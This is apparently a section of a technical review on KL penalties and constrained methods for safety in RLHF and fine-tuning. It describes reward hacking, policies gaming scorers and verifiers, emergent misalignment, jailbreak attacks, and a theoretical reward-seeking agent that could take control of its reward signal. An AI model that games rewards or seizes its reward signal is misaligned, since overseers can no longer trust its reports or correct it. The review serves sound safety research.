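In principle, a second bound could turn a tolerated risk into a coefficient. The divergence ε is at most the average training loss divided by λ·τ, where λ is the coefficient and τ is the smallest weight that the guardrail's scores give the KL term. If the developer will accept a one-percentage-point increase in harm, the tighter form of Pinsker's inequality requires ε to be at most 0.0002 nats. With an average loss of 1 and a τ of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 50,000 to guarantee this.

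Even that calculation would be unreliable. On text that the guardrail rates as perfectly safe, τ is zero and no finite λ is enough. The proof also uses the KL measured on customers' training responses in place of the KL measured on the model's own responses, and the two can differ a lot.

The experiments used a λ of 0.5, chosen by comparing four values on safety and ability in a setting where a well-meaning customer's data contained some harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to two sets of harmful requests, and accuracy on school mathematics problems.

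| λ | Safe on HEx-PHI | Safe on AdvBench | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.1% | 94.0% | 35.6% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 95.0% | 36.4% |
| 1 | 83.9% | 94.0% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 71.2% | 82.1% | 35.9% |

Safety measurements therefore influenced the choice of λ, as they did for copyright, and the value was not derived from the bound. Raising λ from 0.5 to 2 lowered the share of safe responses by about 13 to 14 percentage points, even though the paper's commentary on the theorem says that stronger regularization shrinks the KL term, which suggests that a larger λ should be safer. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because actual harm can rise while the upper bound on it falls. But a developer who chose λ by minimizing the bound would have picked the least safe of the four values.

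## When a small divergence still permits harm

A KL budget can limit how often a policy gives a harmful response, provided the developer knows how often the reference gives it. That limit is weaker if the reference is flawed, and the budget doesn't limit how bad the response is. Several papers published since 2024 examine these weaknesses. One replaces KL with another divergence and gives a formula for the size of the penalty.

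### Rare responses with enormous scores

Suppose the reference gives a certain response with probability e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 485 million. The reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000, while other responses average 0. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises its average reward by 10. Its divergence is

KL = 0.01·ln(0.01/e⁻²⁰) + 0.99·ln 0.99 ≈ 0.154 − 0.010 = 0.144 nats

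If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at that divergence could gain more than about 0.54.

More extreme errors take even less divergence to exploit. If a response scores one million and has a reference probability of e⁻⁴⁰, raising its probability to 1 in 100,000 also adds 10 to the average score and requires only 0.0003 nats. The score is a thousand times higher, but the logarithm of the reference probability has only doubled.

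A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a score x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with such a reward, for any chosen reward level and any KL limit, however small, there is a policy whose average reward is above that level and whose KL is below that limit.

The proof generalizes the example by raising the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold t to c/t, for a fixed c. The average reward then rises by about c or more, while the KL is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/P), where P is the probability that a response from the reference model scores above t. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks toward zero as t rises.

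Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the sum of true value and error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, a policy can earn unlimited proxy reward while its average true value stays about the same as the reference's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that training can achieve nothing useful while the reward climbs and the KL stays small, but despite the name, it doesn't predict disastrous outputs. A held-out gold reward would at least reveal the lack of progress.

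Raising β doesn't solve the problem. With a heavy-tailed reward, the constant Z in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum. A real model has a finite set of responses, so its Z is finite, but the rewards can still be large enough to make the theorem relevant.

A KL budget still limits how often harm occurs. At 0.144 nats, a response with an initial probability of e⁻²⁰ can't make up more than 1% of outputs. But if the *severity* of harm is heavy-tailed, the same theorem applies with harm in place of reward, and no KL budget above zero limits the expected harm. The quantilizer's bound on expected harm still applies in that case.

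The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how training unfolds. They think the danger is greater when a developer caps the KL or uses a controller to hold it at a target. They argue from a toy model, not a proof, that once the average reward is large, the policy gains most by making its exploits more extreme and letting ordinary quality decline to stay within the limit.

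### Light tails and real reward models

Results are much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. The optimal policy weights each response by exp((V + X)/β), where V is true value and X is error. This equals exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), so the policy favours high true value just as strongly as if the proxy had no error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, if true value has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero.

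That prediction conflicts with the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa's team suspect that real errors are not independent of true value, and they give an example in which an unbiased proxy with light-tailed errors still fails. True value follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses, but for those within one standard deviation of average it adds random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre responses with lucky errors. However strictly a developer selects on the proxy, the average true value approaches only 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selected responses concentrate at the top of the mediocre range.)

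To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa's team examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's rewards for random tokens and Starling's rewards for Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous.

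Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The Llama model was so unlikely to generate the best sequence they found that a policy producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

These results are reassuring about the two reward models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed. Other rewards may be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are, so an agent rewarded by trading profit could face the problem even if a chatbot doesn't.

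One remedy is to bound the reward, for instance by clipping it. Right-or-wrong rewards are already bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, although a policy can still game the check. Clipping can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

Another remedy is to replace KL with a different divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses a Rényi divergence of order α above 1. With α = 2, the divergence is the logarithm of the average density ratio. For the policy that gives the 1,000-point response 1% of the time, it is 10.8 nats, compared with a KL of 0.144. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget bounds the reward gain for sub-Weibull tails, a broad class that includes some tails heavier than exponential. This limits how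 far the proxy can be inflated, but it doesn't ensure that true value improves.

### A reference that only imitates people

Even with a well-behaved reward, the reference model may be a poor standard of safety. It learned its behaviour largely by imitating human text, and an imitator can give some probability to things that the people it imitates would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that reinforcement learning can exploit this probability.

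A small KL from the imitator doesn't imply a small KL from the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from the imitator and infinite KL from the people. The imitator can make this error because its training makes KL(people‖imitator) small, which penalizes it for missing things that people do but hardly for adding things that they don't.

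Cohen and colleagues show that careful reasoning under uncertainty makes this gap hard to avoid. Their theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data. It gives each program an initial weight of 2^(−length in bits), so it favours simple explanations.

For any event that has never occurred in the training data, each program that explains how people have behaved so far has a longer version that behaves identically until the event and then pursues reward. The data can't distinguish the two because their predictions have been the same. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the reward-seeking versions together keep at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's posterior probability. A policy that imitates people until the event and then pursues reward therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about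 Δ bits over its whole future.

If Δ = 100, the policy's total divergence is at most 69 nats no matter how long it runs, or an average of 0.00007 nats per token over a million tokens. In the simplest case, where the policy only writes text and receives no observations, the log density ratio of every output is also at most 69 nats. Capping the maximum ratio would then block this policy no better than capping the KL divergence.

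The extra instructions have to describe the reward, the event and a procedure for finding high-reward actions, but none of these descriptions needs to be long. More training data makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, which raises Δ, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows extremely slowly.

Their conclusion that this is dangerous also assumes that near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal, and that the policy can find that behaviour. Real language models only approximate the ideal predictor, and nobody has shown that they reserve probability for reward-seeking programs in this way.

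A tight enough budget could still limit the harm. If the imitator's probability of the reward-seeking behaviour is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the data-processing bound keeps the policy's probability of it below 1 in 1,000 as long as the KL is at most about 0.06 nats. But that budget would have to cover the policy's entire future, which leaves little room for useful learning.

### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen's team tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. In a simulated conversation, a policy played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. Mixtral also served as the reference model for the teacher. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive each student reply was. Each transcript ended at 256 tokens.

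The team first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but found it hard to tune. Once the policy discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they made the penalty strong enough to prevent that, the policy never learned much. They instead built a network whose KL over an episode couldn't exceed a chosen budget, and gradually raised that budget during training to 10 or 20 nats.

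With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies, each with its own reward. The policy used most of its budget early in the conversation to establish a pattern of silence. Mixtral then continued the pattern, so staying silent added little further divergence. With 10 nats, the policy only partly succeeded at this.

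In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat policy 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat policy 88.7% of the time. It judged the 10-nat policy better than the 20-nat policy 82.3% of the time.

Empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones when the total KL budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20, even though the same budget gives a longer conversation a lower average KL per token. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total KL rather than the average per token.

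They also estimate how far the policy moved from real human behaviour. A 10-nat budget roughly corresponds to behaviour that the reference produces once in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that real teachers persistently ignore their students even that often, so the policy had probably moved more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral imitates. This is a guess, because nobody counted such conversations in the training data.

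The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can turn an unlikely but simple pattern into a habit with little KL divergence. It doesn't confirm that reward-seeking behaviour requires especially little divergence, since silence is simple regardless of its reward. The experiment's limits of 10 and 20 nats are also far above the fractions of a nat that the data-processing bound requires for rare harms, so the results don't show that those much smaller budgets would fail.

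### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It keeps every explanation of human behaviour that remains reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those explanations assigns to it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with probability equal to the remainder.

Suppose two plausible explanations give actions A, B and C these probabilities.

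| | A | B | C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | – |
| Explanation 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | – |
| Equal mixture of both | 0.925 | 0.07 | 0.005 | – |
| Cautious imitator | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives C a probability of 0.5%, which reinforcement learning can amplify. The cautious imitator gives C zero probability, so no policy with finite KL from it can choose C. If the cautious imitator's set of explanations includes the true one, it never gives an action a higher probability than the people it imitates do. Any policy within a given KL budget of the cautious imitator is then also within that budget of those people.

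This solves the problem of the unreliable reference, but a developer still has to choose the budget. The cautious imitator also takes too much computation to run exactly, and Cohen's team had no practical approximation to test. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step toward one, but hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic. In theory, the imitator's requests for help become rare over time, but a person still has to be available to answer them.

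### A penalty with a formula for its coefficient

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the reference policy's responses. The two rewards may disagree completely on responses that the reference rarely or never gives. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the policy with less true reward than the reference.

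They measure drift with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the policy's average density ratio minus 1. Let G be the policy's gain over the reference in proxy reward, and G_true its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. For any policy that gives only responses the reference can give, they prove that

G_true ≥ (1/r)·(G − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

The proof puts both rewards on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that could mislead the policy, and its variance under the reference is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), so any larger gain in the proxy must include some gain in true reward.

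The table applies the theorem to quantilizers, assuming normally distributed proxy rewards and a correlation of 0.8. Gains are in standard deviations.

| Responses kept | KL in nats | √χ² | Proxy gain | Lower bound on true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Top quarter | 1.39 | 1.73 | 1.27 | 0.29 |
| Top 10% | 2.30 | 3.00 | 1.75 | −0.06 |
| Top 1% | 4.61 | 9.95 | 2.67 | −4.13 |

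The theorem guarantees an improvement for the first two. True reward may still rise for the others, but the correlation assumption doesn't ensure it.

A χ² penalty is also large for the policy that gives a 1,000-point response 1% of the time. Its KL is only 0.144 nats, but its √χ² is about 220. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the theorem would guarantee an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeded 31 standard deviations, and this policy gains only 10.

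Multiplying the bound by constants turns it into a training objective. The developer maximizes the proxy reward minus λ·√χ², where

λ = σ·√(1 − r²)

and σ is the proxy's standard deviation over the reference's responses. With σ = 1, the coefficient is 0.6 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.31 at 0.95. A more reliable proxy needs a weaker penalty.

This method comes closer than any other published method to deriving the coefficient. It starts from the requirement that true reward shouldn't fall below the reference's and uses quantities that a developer could try to measure. However, the requirement concerns average true reward, not a tolerated amount of harm. A developer could define true reward as the absence of harm, and a bound of zero or more would then mean that expected harm doesn't rise. The proxy would then have to correlate with harmlessness.

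The formula also doesn't give a value for β. A small χ² implies a small KL, but the 0.144-nat policy shows that χ² can be very large when KL is small.

### What a developer would have to estimate

σ is easy to estimate by scoring a sample of the reference's responses with the proxy. Estimating r also requires the true reward of those responses, perhaps from careful human ratings, and the estimate can be wrong if the sample misses rare disasters. Suppose the measured correlation is 0.8, but one in a million of the reference's responses is 1,000 standard deviations worse than usual. Such responses double the variance of true reward and lower the actual correlation to about 0.57, so λ should be 0.82σ instead of 0.6σ. A sample of 10,000 rated responses would include none of them 99% of the time.

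Like KL, χ² is hard to estimate when rare responses matter. In the example with the 1,000-point response, nearly all of the χ² divergence comes from 1% of the policy's responses, which a small batch can miss.

For agents, the penalty has to account for the situations their actions lead to. Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, this is equivalent to comparing actions. But when an agent acts in an unpredictable environment, small changes in each action can add up to very different outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing only the difference in actions can't, in general, guarantee an improvement, whichever of the usual divergences a developer chooses.

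Their simulation of diabetes treatment shows how a small divergence can permit serious harm. The proxy reward emphasizes the cost of insulin, and the true reward measures risk to the patient's health. One policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy, so its individual decisions differed little from the reference's. Over time, this pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. At their best coefficients, KL and χ² penalties on actions did not improve on the reference, while the same penalties on occupancy measures reduced the health risk by about a third.

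### KL and χ² compared in RLHF

Laidlaw's team also compared the penalties on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. They used a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as a stand-in for true reward. They trained five seeds per setting and used GPT-4o mini to compare the responses with the reference model's. The table shows the best coefficient for each penalty.

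| Penalty | Coefficient | Median true reward | Median win rate | Range of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, untrained | – | 16.37 | – | – |
| None | 0 | 9.16 | – | – |
| KL | 0.025 | 16.81 | 51.5% | 11.9% to 53.8% |
| χ² | 0.0008 | 16.94 | 52.8% | 52.0% to 54.0% |

The medians are close, and the main difference is consistency. One of the five KL runs ended in reward hacking, and none of the χ² runs did.

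The comparison probably understates what a KL penalty can do, and some of the advantage of χ² may come from how the team estimated KL. They added the k3 estimate to the loss, where it pulls too weakly on responses that have become much more likely. When a response is 1,000 times more likely than at the start, this penalty pulls toward the reference with a strength of 0.025, compared with 0.17 for a correct KL gradient and 0.8 for the χ² penalty as implemented.

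In these experiments, the team tried a range of multiples of σ for χ² and a wider range of coefficients for KL, then reported the value with the highest true reward. They never calculated λ from a measured correlation. For χ² on the full occupancy measure, the best λ was σ/5 in a traffic simulation and σ/50 in a pandemic simulation. The formula would give those values only for correlations of 0.98 and 0.9998. The language-model code also penalizes χ² rather than its square root, so the formula wouldn't apply there directly.

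In the diabetes simulation, the coefficient was chosen using a safety measurement, because the true reward measured risk to the patient. In the language-model experiment, the larger reward model measured general quality instead.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend this approach by considering every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst one. In the notation above, the worst-case gain in true reward is

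r·G − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G²)

The penalty's coefficient relative to the proxy gain is √(1 − r²)/r. At a correlation of 0.4, this is 2.3, compared with 0.92 in Laidlaw's formula (with σ = 1), although it multiplies a smaller quantity because G² is subtracted. Both expressions are zero when G = √((1 − r²)·χ²), so they guarantee an improvement for exactly the same policies, but they can rank those policies differently.

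Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method had undertrained the classifier it uses to estimate density ratios between occupancy measures. As a result, policies still reached situations that the reference never visited, where the theory offers no protection. Training the classifier longer made this less common.

They point out that Laidlaw's team chose coefficients using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. But they know of no principled way to choose the correlation r either. Although r was supposed to be a measured property of the reward, they tuned it by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic simulation, 0.9 for diabetes and 0.4 for RLHF.

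Developers have been slow to adopt such alternatives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that KL was still the most popular penalty in RLHF as of 2026, and that many other regularization methods are used for one model and dropped by the next.

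## Tests of the penalty as a safeguard, and what developers say it is for

Theory shows that a model can cause serious harm even when its KL divergence from the reference model is small, but not how often a KL penalty prevents harm in practice. Several teams have measured how safely models trained with a penalty behave. The results depend largely on whether the reference model is safer than the model that training without the penalty would produce.

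### Penalties against emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can change its behaviour far beyond them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with hidden vulnerabilities. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question about lifestyle. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It matters to companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, because the danger may not be apparent from the data.

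*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compares five defences that such a company could apply during training. One adds a penalty to the training loss for KL divergence from the original model, computed on the customer's training data. The researchers fine-tuned open models on four datasets designed to cause emergent misalignment, covering code, law, medicine and security, then asked them general questions. They also checked whether each defence let the model learn harmless tasks.

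The KL penalty was quite effective against emergent misalignment, and the models' answers stayed coherent. But it also made the models do poorly on a synthetic arithmetic task that required behaviour unlike the original model's, and it kept them from learning the narrow behaviour in the customer's data. The team counts the second failure as a drawback because a provider may want to allow narrow tasks that do little harm.

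This drawback is unsurprising because KL counts harmless and harmful changes alike. Kaczér and colleagues call the penalty "agnostic to the type of behavior change".

The penalty worked on general questions even though the team applied it only to the customer's data, which is better than the gaps in coverage described earlier would suggest. This may be because the model barely learned the bad examples and so had little to generalize from, which would also explain why it didn't learn the narrow behaviour. The protection may be fragile, though. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others in which a little further training without the penalty made the misalignment spread.

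The defence that did best overall mixes ordinary question-and-answer examples into the customer's data. The team selects examples that are likely under an aligned model and unlikely under deliberately misaligned ones, and removes refusals because including them made the model's other answers less coherent. Unlike a KL penalty, which discourages any change in behaviour, this method discourages one particular change.

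### When the reference is the less safe model

The penalty preserves the reference model's behaviour, including its faults. When training is meant to make a model safer, a stronger penalty can therefore leave it more dangerous than a weaker one would.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Safety Instincts*. They had noticed that chat models predict each next token with more certainty, or lower entropy, when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply. Their method rewards low entropy and needs no safety labels. They trained models with GRPO on 15,000 prompts, then attacked them with 20 jailbreak methods, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. The table shows how often the model resisted at different values of β.

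| β | Attacks resisted | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | reasoning down 5.6 points, coding down 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | maintained |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | best general scores in the sweep |
| 0.01 | 93.6% | – |

The scores match those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which resisted 84.3% of attacks before training. At β = 0.01, 6.4% of attacks succeeded, about seven times as many as at 0.001, so a developer who chose a larger penalty to be cautious would have picked the least safe of the four models.

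The stronger penalty probably had an effect of this size because it slowed training. The formula for the optimum doesn't explain it. In the same model, harmful answers had an average entropy 0.68 higher than safe ones, and even at β = 0.01, a reward gap of that size would make harmful answers vanishingly rare once training converged. If the team used GRPO's usual KL estimator, that would add to the slowdown, because its correction is strongest for responses that have become much rarer, which in safety training are the harmful ones.

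Shen and colleagues recommend KL coefficients between 0.0005 and 0.005 to balance safety and ability. They chose this range partly using a safety measurement, but they set no maximum attack rate. The penalty was used here to protect usefulness. Late in training, the models occasionally refused harmless questions, and the team suggests early stopping or a suitable KL penalty as a remedy.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that, near convergence, a model trained with a KL penalty has to give up some of its average return (reward minus the penalty) to make bad outputs rarer. This is because the penalized optimum keeps some probability on every response that the reference model can produce.

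As the first section showed, the penalized objective equals a constant minus β·KL(π‖π*). Removing every bad output from the optimum π* therefore lowers the objective by β·ln[1/(1 − p)], where p is the total probability of bad outputs under π*. With the paper's KL weight of 10, the reduction is about 0.01 units of reward if bad outputs have a probability of 0.1%, and about 1.05 units if they have a probability of 10%. The conflict is therefore serious only when bad outputs are common. The paper used a weight of 10 because weights of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty.

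A penalty can also make a failure worse by keeping the output fluent. During OpenAI's 2019 experiments with human preferences, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model optimized for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

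They might not have noticed the problem from the KL divergence either. If rewards are spread symmetrically around their average, the optimal policy for the reversed reward has the same KL divergence from the reference as the optimal policy for the intended one.

### Penalties against reward hacking

Papers most often justify the penalty as a guard against reward hacking, but recent tests offer limited support for this. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes training models in simulated rule systems that contain loopholes. Using a KL term to hold the model near its reference changed its search for loopholes only marginally, as did two other forms of regularization. Deducting up to 20 times as many points for bad outcomes didn't stop the search either. As long as some reward remained available within the rules, the models kept adapting toward loopholes that earned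 it.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, used a model small enough to calculate the probability of every answer. The model has about 100,000 parameters and multiplies single-digit numbers, with 64 problems and 100 possible answers. For each problem, a faulty verifier accepts the correct answer and one wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer and tracked the share of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over the problems.

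In theory, the penalized optimum, like the filtered model, keeps this share at its reference value of about 13% for every β above zero. A larger β would make accepted answers less common without making them less likely to be wrong.

In actual training, the share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one problem, and rose to 16% when the same wrong answer passed on all 64. The 16% figure is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so it is much less certain than the 2.5% figure. With a learning rate three times higher, the share in the second case rose by 60 percentage points.

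Li and colleagues trace the pattern to the use of one set of weights for every problem. Training on a problem where a wrong answer is accepted raises that answer's probability on all problems, while training on one where it is rejected lowers it. When the team gave every problem its own parameters, the pattern disappeared.

A penalty strong enough to hold this model near the theoretical optimum would prevent the large increases, but it would also prevent the decreases and lower accuracy. At β = 0.3, for example, the optimal policy would answer a problem correctly only 76% of the time if the reference did so 10% of the time and the verifier made no mistakes. Repairing the verifier doesn't lower accuracy in this way, but the choice of repair matters. Two patches that removed the same number of verifier errors led to accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points. The team recommends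 starting with mistakes the model already repeats across many problems. Results from a toy multiplier can't show how large these effects are in a real language model, though the theoretical result holds at any size.

### Limits stated as harm

Some methods limit a measure of harm directly instead of relying on a divergence limit to contain it. Most of them set the weight on harm during training, much like the controllers for constrained reinforcement learning described earlier.

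Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this approach to RLHF in *Safe RLHF*. They asked labelers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The cost is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. Training maximizes average reward while keeping average cost at or below a threshold. It alternates between updating the policy and updating a Lagrange multiplier λ, the weight on harm, which grows while average cost is above the threshold and shrinks once it is below.

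Dai and colleagues wanted to require every response to be safe, but found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. They instead constrained the average cost and added a constant, d, to control how often harmful responses occur. The constant controls that frequency only loosely, because cost is a score rather than a probability, and its average can hide rare failures just as an average gold reward can.

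Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, criticize how that cost model learns from comparisons. When labelers rank two harmless responses, training raises the cost of the slightly riskier one, sometimes far enough to mark it as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues instead train a classifier on safe and unsafe labels. They also replace the moving multiplier with a fixed λ, which applies only while the average cost exceeds the threshold.

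Their theorem comes close to calculating a coefficient from a tolerated harm. If no reward exceeds R_max and the developer accepts exceeding the threshold by at most ε, then λ should be at least R_max/ε. The argument is short. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective must score at least as well on it as the best policy within the threshold. So λ times the excess harm can't be larger than the reward gained by breaking the limit, which is at most R_max if rewards run from 0 to R_max. (The theorem also allows rewards down to −R_max. The gain can then be twice as large, and λ would have to double.)

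With rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerated excess of one percentage point, λ would have to be at least 1,000. In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate fixed value by experiment instead of using the formula. This value doesn't depend on R_max, and they report that a reasonable λ kept safety high in tests of several values.

### A budget on the rate of harmful answers

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, states the limit in the terms an operator would use. The model may help with at most a given share of harmful requests and refuse at most a given share of legitimate ones. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, using GRPO and a budget of 10% for each rate. After every step, the multiplier for harm changes by

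new λ = λ + 0.5·(measured rate − budget)

and stays between 0 and 10. If the measured rate is 20%, λ grows by 0.05 per step. A second multiplier does the same for refusals.

Han found two ways this simple scheme fails. The first comes from errors in the automatic scorer that measures the rates. If the scorer overstates a rate by b, the controller steers the true rate to the budget minus b. Han's scorer measured an 18% refusal rate on legitimate requests, when the true figure was about 2%. The measured rate could fall to 10% only if the true rate were negative, so the refusal multiplier kept climbing and pushed the model away from refusing anything, including harmful requests. Han corrected the scorer's scale with a few hundred labeled responses.

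The other failure comes from GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation. On a harmful request, the penalized reward is 1 − (1 + λ)·p, where p is the scorer's probability that the response is harmful. The standard deviation is proportional to 1 + λ, so dividing by it cancels that factor and λ has no effect on training. Han avoided this by leaving the rewards unscaled or by standardizing each objective before weighting it.

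The original model gave harmful answers to 17.1% of about 1,000 adversarial prompts that weren't used in training, according to an independent AI judge. Training with both repairs reduced this to 4.8%, compared with 8.9% for standard GRPO and 7.6% with an uncorrected scorer, all averaged over three runs. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests reduced its rate to 5.0%, but it then refused 25% of a set of legitimate queries, compared with 4% for the trained model.

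Han kept the KL coefficient, β, at 0.02, so these runs also show how little one can learn about harm from β and the divergence. The runs in the table differ only in how they scale rewards. Each method was run once, with the same budget and corrected scorer.

| Model | Final KL | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 17.1% |
| Rewards standardized within each group | 0.037 | 10.6% |
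| Rewards standardized within each batch | 0.032 | 7.5% |
| Rewards left unscaled | 0.024 | 7.1% |
| Each objective standardized separately | 0.048 | 5.0% |

The safest model diverged furthest from the reference, and the most harmful model was the one that didn't diverge at all. A KL cap of 0.04 would have ruled out the best result.

In single runs with a different scorer, tightening the budget from 20% to 10% to 5% lowered the harmful-answer rate from 12.0% to 7.6% to 6.5%. The run with the 5% budget still had not met it when training stopped after 80 steps. When Han repeated the 10% budget with other seeds, one of the three runs hardly improved on training without a budget.

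This fits the definition of a safety criterion more directly than any KL setting, because the developer sets a rate of harm and training finds the weight that achieves it. The weight would have been hard to guess. Fixing λ at 2, its peak value in the run with a 10% budget, gave 8.1% harmful answers. Fixing it at 1.42, its final value in that run, gave 12.0%, about the same as training with no budget.

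Someone still has to choose the rate. Han says that an operator would tolerate at most a few percent, so the 10% budget demonstrates the method more than it meets a real requirement. The limit also applies to the scorer's verdicts on the training prompts, and a policy could learn to pass the scorer without becoming safer. Finally, the method needs harm to be common enough to measure in small batches, so it couldn't enforce a limit of one in a million.

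### Limiting how many safe answers get worse

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) addresses fine-tuning on customers' data, half of which was harmful in the main experiments. Entesari and Fazlyab measure how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of safe answers to 5,000 harmful or sensitive prompts. They allow at most 5% of these answers to drop by more than 0.1 nats. A drop of 0.1 nats makes an answer about 10% less likely.

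This kind of limit, on how often something may happen, is called a chance constraint. They prefer it to a limit on the average drop, which could hide large losses on a few prompts.

Counting violations gives no gradient to train on, so the method replaces the count with a smooth upper bound. At the settings used, the bound equals 10 times each drop, with gains counted as zero. Keeping its average below 0.05 therefore means keeping the average drop below 0.005 nats, or 25 nats in total over 5,000 answers. About five answers becoming a hundred times less likely would use up that total, whereas the stated 5% would allow 250. In this form, the method does limit an average, but the limit is very strict, and improvements on some prompts can't offset losses on others.

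A formula gives the multiplier directly, so it doesn't need gradual adjustment. Before each step, the method estimates how fast the planned update would use up the remaining allowance. If that is too fast, the method subtracts just enough of the direction that uses up the allowance to bring the update back to the permitted rate. With these settings, a single step can use the whole remaining allowance but, to a first approximation, no more. The guarantee requires exact gradients. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that estimates from small batches can lead to violations, and suggest a safety margin to reduce them.

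They report that the method consistently outperformed earlier defences on models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. But it measures harm only indirectly. The average drop is closely related to KL(π_ref‖π) on a set of safe answers, so the method is partly a divergence limit that covers only the prompts where divergence is most worrying. A safe answer can also become less likely because another safe answer has become more likely, and this counts as damage under the limit.

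### The purposes that papers state

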